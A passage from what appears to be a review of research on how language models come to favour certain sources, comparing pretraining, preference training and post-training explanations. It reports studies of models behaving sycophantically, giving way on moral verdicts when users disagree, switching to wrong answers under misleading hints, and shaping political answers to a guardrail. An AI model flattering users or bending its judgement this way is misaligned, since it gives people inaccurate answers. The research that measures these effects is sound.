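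The effect was stronger when the tags were more dependable, and it disappeared when each tag was right half the time. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of the people, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the answers. It gave more weight to false definitions with the reliable tag than to true definitions with the unreliable one. Relying on the tag usually improved the model's predictions, but in these cases it led the model to follow a source against the other evidence in its training.

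A model could inherit a source effect from its training data without copying anyone's deference to the source. For example, it could come to favour claims attributed to scientific journals because journals' claims agree with much of the other text in that data. Filtering the data for passages that defer to scientists would miss this cause.

The experiment was quite different from real pretraining, because the data were artificial and all but one of the main tests began with a model already trained on ordinary text. A tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weak version of the effect. Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at a billion parameters and grew with model size. In one test, the model learned more from definitions with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

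The experiment also concerns what a model learns from text during training. A source-label experiment instead puts the label in the prompt and keeps the model's parameters fixed. A model that has learned more from reliable sources won't necessarily rate a statement higher when the statement names a reliable source.

### What preference training adds

Post-training can change a model's source preferences. Khan and colleagues tested two models built on the same Llama base model. Meta had tuned one to follow instructions, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had tuned the other on text written by its reasoning model R1. Their source preferences differed markedly. Khan and colleagues contrast this result with the claim that pretraining mostly determines a model's biases, but it comes from only one pair of models.

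Song, Park and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They studied models that search the web for a user and pick a product, a hotel or a scientific paper. In one test, they took pairs of products that met the same requirements and swapped the shops' web addresses. All 12 models chose a product more often under the address of a shop they favoured, by 19 to 65 percentage points.

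The researchers then tried to create such a preference in three smaller models using direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, a model is shown two answers to the same request and trained to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Here, each answer picked one of two products, and the preferred answer always picked the product better suited to the request. Song and colleagues varied how often the better product carried the name of a particular invented shop, such as "Kelto". After 5,000 training pairs, they tested the models on new pairs of equally suitable products. They repeated the experiment with Amazon against three real competitors.

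| How often the shop had the better product in training | Invented shop chosen afterwards | Amazon chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | about 50% | 54–63% |
| 50% | 49–51% | 50–52% |
| 80% | 70–75% | 78–83% |
| 20% | 25–29% | 18–25% |

The models learned to favour a shop even though the preferred answers depended only on how well the products met the requests. Human preference data could have the same effect even if no rater favours a source. If answers that cite government agencies tend to be more accurate, and raters reward accuracy, a model may learn to favour government agencies. This experiment does not show whether real preference data contain links as strong as 80%.

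The Amazon results also show that balanced data can remove an existing preference. This does not establish whether the preference came from pretraining or post-training, since post-training might remove it in either case.

Preference data can come from models instead of people. Developers commonly take both answers in each pair from other models and treat the stronger model's answer as the preferred one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained this way can pick up habits from the models that wrote the answers. Across 15 training runs, the more sycophantic the model behind the preferred answers was, relative to the model behind the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model became. A chatbot might acquire a source effect from another chatbot in the same way, and comparing it with people would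 not reveal this.

### Following one habit through training

Several groups have measured sycophancy at successive training checkpoints. Kumar and Chopra found that sycophancy differs from deference to a source when they removed each from a model separately, but the checkpoint experiments still show what we can learn from a full training history.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from the training histories of 30 open models. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story and a verdict on it, presented as the model's own earlier answer. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They measured sycophancy as the increase in the probability that the model changed its verdict when the user disagreed, compared with when the user made a neutral remark.

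Most of the models were already sycophantic before post-training. But in OLMo-3 7B, the extra probability jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 late in pretraining, within 2,000 steps of when its developers began mixing in instruction data. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until instruction tuning, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. A bias in a recent base model is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model learned the bias from ordinary human writing, because developers may already have added the kind of text used in post-training.

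Post-training changed average sycophancy only modestly, by a median of 0.11 in either direction. It had a much larger effect on which stories a model gave way on. Huang and Cai tried to use earlier checkpoints to predict which stories these would be for each finished model, after allowing for how readily each checkpoint changed its verdict without pressure. For one version of Llama, a checkpoint taken after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. A model that other developers had trained from the same base removed only 19%. The base model removed at most 15% for any finished model in this comparison.

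This finding can be reconciled with the result of swapping instruction data, where models with the same backbone had more similar biases. Itzhak and colleagues lightly tuned models with different backbones and found a small resemblance within each family. Huang and Cai looked at finished models from the same family and found large differences between them. Pretraining could determine how susceptible a model is in general, while post-training determines which items and labels affect it most. The stronger meaning of "similar to people" depends on the second of these, because it requires the same items and labels to have the largest effects in models and people.

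Human preferences may contribute less to sycophancy than many researchers have assumed. Sycophancy is usually attributed to people rewarding answers that agree with them. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), preference training raised one measure of sycophancy in OLMo 3 by only 2.2 percentage points. Instruction tuning raised it by 8.0 points, and a final stage that rewards answers that a program verifies as correct raised it by 11.7 points.

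Researchers could follow source effects through training in the same way. OLMo 2's developers have released checkpoints from early pretraining to the end of post-training, and *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses 275 of them to track social stereotypes. Base models do not reliably answer a request for a rating, but a researcher can compare the probabilities they give to possible answers. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) measures source preferences this way, by giving models two conflicting tables and checking how the answer probabilities change when each table names a source. All 13 of its models were instruction-tuned. Running the same test on their base models would show whether the preferences existed before post-training.

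## Explanations that compete with inheritance from human text

Human writing contains both opinions and facts about sources. A model trained on a lot of scorn for hackers might mark down any argument from a hackers' club. A model that has learned what the club campaigns for could instead infer that the club is unlikely to have written a plea to strengthen national security. Both models would have learned from human text, but only the first would have copied a human opinion of the source.

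The same fact about a source could raise or lower a rating. A model with information about Beijing's position on Taiwan could rate a Chinese supporter of independence lower for being out of character, or higher for speaking against expectation.

Valuations copied from human text may explain why a model's judgement changes with a statement's source label or wording, but there are four main alternatives. The model may answer on the source's behalf, follow a position it learned in post-training, recognise a published experiment, or draw the conclusion that any competent reader would draw. All four may rely on facts learned from human text, but none requires the model to have copied anyone's valuation. Recognition is a borderline case, because the model would have learned the pattern from reports of how people behave, not from text in which people behave that way.

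### Answering for the source

A prompt that names an author and asks how far the model agrees with a text is ambiguous, because the model may either report its own agreement or judge whether that author would say such a thing. Germani and Spitale give much the same explanation for the low ratings of texts attributed to Chinese authors on Taiwan and to American authors on public healthcare. They call this a procedural shortcut and contrast it with human biases, which they see as rooted in group identity.

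If this explanation is right, a Chinese label should help statements in favour of unification, and clearly asking for the model's own view should remove the effect. The label should also make no difference when the named source is the model itself, because the source's view and the model's are then the same. DeepSeek does not fit this last prediction, since it rejected a pro-independence text attributed to itself on the grounds that the text was contrary to the One-China policy. Perhaps the words "from China" in the label led it to answer for a more official version of itself, but that adds another explanation.

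Some of the written reasons that Loi collected come close to judging whether the source would make the statement. Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of an argument for Germany's debt limit from 0.65 to 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the Social Democrats. It wrote that the attribution raised questions about the stance's "authenticity or representativeness". But the same model gave an argument for loosening the limit a higher rating when the prompt attributed it to a politician known for fiscal strictness, which it would not have done if it were judging whether he would say it.

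The model may not interpret the task the same way each time. After one conversation in which its ratings did not change, it wrote that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it. After another in which its ratings varied by 0.40, it wrote that the exercise was a good reminder to consider the source.

Rewording the request is a simple way to test whether a model is adopting the author's opinion. In *Whose Facts Win?*, the models' preferences between sources were stable when the researchers changed the prompts. However, the models had to choose between conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and events, so there was no author's opinion to adopt. An equivalent test for opinions would ask the model for its own view and tell it to disregard what the author would think.

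### Caution or an official line from post-training

Developers train chatbots to be careful about some subjects. If this training causes the effect, the effect should be strongest on those subjects, whoever the author is, and the base model should not show it.

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?* (*Harvard Misinformation Review*), tried to separate the effects of such rules, which they call guardrails, from those of training data. In March 2025 they had GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek rated China's leader, Xi Jinping, higher than the other three models did. But it rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi, put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights, and gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings for places. A model that simply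 followed the Chinese government's positions would not have given these ratings.

They looked for the source of DeepSeek's leanings in three ways. First, they compared languages, since text in each language reflects different media. DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o's ratings followed a broadly similar pattern, which suggests that the text influenced the ratings more than a Chinese developer's rules did. But a developer can also train a model to be more careful in one language than in another.

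Chang and colleagues also read DeepSeek's reasoning. For a question about Xi, the reasoning described the topic as highly sensitive and included a note to avoid commenting on his domestic policies. The answer that followed promised resolute support for his leadership. Chang and colleagues think this directly exposes a guardrail. It is good evidence that caution shaped the answer, but a model could also have learned this caution from how Chinese publications write about Xi.

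Third, they assigned DeepSeek and GPT-4o an attitude to each leader and asked the models how far they agreed with false stories about that leader. When the assigned attitude was more favourable, the models agreed more with flattering stories and mostly agreed less with damaging ones. However, DeepSeek rejected the damaging stories about Xi and Macron equally firmly whatever attitude it had been given. A rule could produce such unvarying answers, but the Macron story was a false claim about his wife's gender, so in that case a rule against abusive content is as likely as a political one.

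Chang and colleagues did not vary any model's training, and they say it is difficult to attribute a bias to its cause. They also measured attitudes to leaders, which could differ from how a leader's or nation's name affects the rating of a text.

Base models provide a more direct test, though the available results concern hints rather than source labels. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. They counted how often models that answered correctly without the hint switched to the wrong answer with it.

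| Model family | Switches, base model | Switches, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Researchers concluded in July 2026 that post-training largely creates the susceptibility. Qwen was the exception, perhaps because its developers had used chatbots to filter and write some of its pretraining text.

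Three months later, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which has the same two lead authors, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that most base models answer few questions correctly when the prompt is formatted as a chat, so they have few correct answers to abandon and look resistant to hints. When the prompt was plain text, base models often followed hints. Post-training significantly reduced how often models followed hints in four of six models, but raised it in OLMo-2 from 33% to 43% of the questions compared.

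They also trained Llama's base model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's responses, none of which contained a hint. Afterwards it followed hints in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Post-training can therefore bring out a tendency that no developer meant to teach, but the tendency seems to predate post-training. Itzhak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about other biases by swapping instruction data.

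These results are evidence against the idea that post-training creates a general tendency to follow cues. Post-training may still have taught DeepSeek a particular position on Taiwan, which is a much narrower habit. Testing that would require running DeepSeek's base model on the same statements and labels, with plain-text prompts.

### Recognising a published experiment

A model might recognise a famous experiment from its training text and reproduce the textbook result. If so, the effect should be strong with the original material and weak with new material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could recall items from four published questionnaires, score them, and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score, so models have some of the knowledge this explanation requires.

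In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested whether models use such knowledge by running classic experiments with and without naming them. One was Asch's line experiment, in which a person matches the length of a line after several others have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of Asch's participants went along with the group. gpt-oss-120B never did when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model went along 83.3% of the time, sometimes after first stating the right answer. It went along 39.2% of the time when invented strings of symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models hardly conformed in any of these conditions.

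The framing effect also depended on the name. People tend to prefer the certain outcome when the options are described as lives saved, and the gamble when the same options are described as lives lost. The effect is the difference between the two wordings in the share of choices that go to the certain outcome.

| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease problem | 0.020 | 0.619 |
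| Invented problem | 0.019 | 0.787 |

The human figure is about 0.50. In gpt-oss-120B, the effect was larger in the invented problem than in the textbook one. It should have been smaller if the model were repeating a remembered result. The model may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and produced that result, or it may have treated the name as an instruction.

The column for prompts that did not name the experiment is more relevant to source labels, because prompts in source-label experiments don't usually name the experiment either. The disease problem is one of the best-known in psychology, yet gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect until it was told what the experiment was. Either it did not recognise the problem, or recognising it was not enough to produce the effect. Naming the experiment did not produce a sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing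 project because of money already spent. Bose ran the framing and sunk-cost experiments on this model only, and used one familiar and one invented scenario for framing.

In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) looked for recognition in a model's reasoning. They studied five temporal illusions, which make one stretch of time feel longer than another of equal length. Earlier researchers had mostly used sights and sounds, but Bao and Srikumar wrote pairs of short stories. In one pair, Emily spends an evening either busy with household tasks or watching a ceiling fan, and the reader has to say which evening felt longer to her. They asked 60 people and 14 models about such pairs, from both the character's point of view and the reader's.

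People showed the expected illusion in seven of the ten combinations of illusion and viewpoint. The models leaned in the same direction in all seven, and on average chose the option the research predicted 17 percentage points more often than people did. One possible reason is that the models' training data included that research.

Qwen3-32B's reasoning provides no clear support for this. In 386 of 1,000 reasoning traces, the model appealed to psychological research or a named theory, most often "cognitive load theory", although the prompt had not asked for an explanation. But it chose the illusory option in 80.7% of these traces and 81.7% of the others, a difference of −1.0 points (95% confidence interval −6.8 to 4.7), so mentioning research did not noticeably strengthen the illusion. Qwen3-8B made broadly similar choices without this kind of reasoning.

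The comparison does not rule out recognition, because a model can use what it has learned without mentioning it, and a trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Bao and Srikumar also cannot tell whether a phrase like "psychological studies suggest" reflects knowledge of the illusions or is just a habitual way of talking about such questions. As a simpler explanation for the stronger effects, they suggest that a model gives the typical answer more consistently than individual people do.

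Recognition of earlier experiments is a weak explanation of the best-known source-label results. Germani and Spitale used newly written statements, and no earlier experiment could have supplied the specific finding that a Chinese label matters on Taiwan but not on climate policy. Newer models may have learned from their paper, so repeating the study today would require different topics. Recognition is a more serious concern when researchers reuse published items, such as the moral scenarios that Schröder and colleagues reworded, although Llama 3.1 70B stayed closer to people in that study than the two GPT models did.

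### Reasoning as any competent reader would

Calculators make fewer arithmetic mistakes than people do, and anyone who knows this should trust a calculator's answer more. If people and models both do so, neither need have copied the other. They may have converged, meaning that they reached the same conclusion because they have similar information. If so, a label's effect should grow with the source's reliability and the reader's uncertainty, and disappear when the label carries no information.

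Some results fit well with the explanation that models respond to the strength of the evidence. Nine models in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adopted a stated value less often when the user wrote "I believe the answer is" than when the user wrote "my calculator showed". The median difference was 0.176, and hedged reports mostly fell in between. The models had only the user's word in both cases, but a report of a calculation is still better evidence than a belief.

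Bose found a similar dependence on knowledge in anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. On an index where 0 means ignoring the number and 1 means repeating it, gpt-oss-120B scored 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. People score about 0.49. Repeating the number was arguably reasonable for invented quantities, since the model had no other information. But anchors influence people even when they have some knowledge, and the experiment included no questions on which the model had only partial knowledge.

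Invented sources help separate knowledge of a particular source from expectations about its type. *Whose Facts Win?* attributed conflicting facts to invented newspapers, government agencies, people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. No training text could have praised or criticised these particular sources, so the models must have relied on the type of source. The preference alone does not show whether they copied people's general respect for institutions or inferred reliability from the fact that institutions are often better informed about, say, when a building was constructed.

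Neither explanation fully fits two further results from the same experiments. Repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse a model's preference, which careful reasoning does not predict, because repetition added no evidence. Most models also slightly preferred women to men as sources, although the studies of people cited in the paper found men more credible, so copying people's valuations does not predict this preference. Post-training against sexism might explain it, but the experiments did not test this.

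The strongest evidence against convergence is that two small models gave weight to sources after being told those sources had zero accuracy. The rating of zero for a Chinese supporter of Taiwan's independence is also hard to justify as a Bayesian inference. Convergence may therefore explain why GPT-6 Sol follows the better of two records, but not these cases. The explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different models.

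A researcher could separate convergence from copied valuations by training a model on text about two invented newspapers. Most writers would praise the first, even though its reports often contradicted the rest of the text, and mock the second, even though its reports were accurate. The model would rate the first newspaper as more reliable if it had copied the writers' valuations, and the second if it had reasoned from the newspapers' records.

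### The same questions in three languages

If models pick up biases from what people write, a model's biases might differ between languages and resemble those of each language's speakers. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, compared 169 people with three models in English, Hebrew and Russian. They did not study source labels. Among other questions, they asked whether a word is more likely to have R (or the corresponding letter) in first or third place. Third place is correct in all three languages, but people tend to choose first because words that begin with the letter come to mind more easily. The table shows the share of correct answers.

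| Language | People | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24% | 59% | 72% | 95% |
| Hebrew | 24% | 71% | 72% | 100% |
| Russian | 36% | 94% | 43% | 70% |

Russian speakers did best of the three groups. GPT-4o also did best in Russian, but Claude and Gemini did worst.

Another question asked which passengers an airline agent must check to enforce a rule about passports. People often look only for cases that would confirm such a rule. Russian speakers again did best, with 49% correct, compared with 29% for Hebrew speakers and 19% for English speakers. GPT-4o did worst in Russian, scoring 45%, compared with at least 84% in the other two languages. Claude and Gemini were almost always right.

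The last question was whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word. The answer is "yes" in Russian and "no" in the other two languages, so scores are not directly comparable across languages. But within Russian, 19% of people answered correctly, compared with 92% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude.

Language clearly mattered, but the models' errors did not follow those of the people who speak each language. This is evidence against a simple version of inheritance, in which a model reproduces the biases of people who speak the language it is using. The evidence is limited because the experiment had only three questions and between 53 and 58 people per language. The models also had an extra instruction to disregard well-known puzzles. A model learns from all its languages together, so English text may also shape its Russian answers.

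Changing the language is a poor substitute for changing the training text, because the amount of relevant text the model learned from and the post-training it received may also differ between languages.

### Which test separates which explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts for an existing source effect under six tests. "Stays" means the effect should remain much the same, and "goes" means it should largely disappear. The last column lists relevant past experiments, many of them on other effects.

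| Test | Copied valuations | Answering for the source | Post-training on certain subjects | Recognised experiment | Competent inference | Already run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source with stated views and record | Goes, unless its type is familiar | Follows its views | Goes | May stay | Follows its record | Yes, with types of source (*Whose Facts Win?*) and with stated records (Zhang and colleagues) |
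| Base model, in plain text | Stays | May stay | Goes | May stay | May stay | Yes, with hints (*Many Biases, One Circuit*) |
| Instruction to give its own view, not the author's | Stays | Goes | Stays | May stay | Stays | Other rewordings (*Whose Facts Win?*) |
| New experiment with no published result | Stays | Stays | Stays | Goes | Stays | New content for known effects (Bose) |
| Different language | Follows its speakers | Stays | May change | May weaken | Stays | Yes, with other biases (Grander and colleagues) and ratings of leaders (Chang and colleagues) |
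| Training text without praise or blame for sources, but with the same facts | Goes | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Artificial sources that differ in accuracy (Krasheninnikov and colleagues) |
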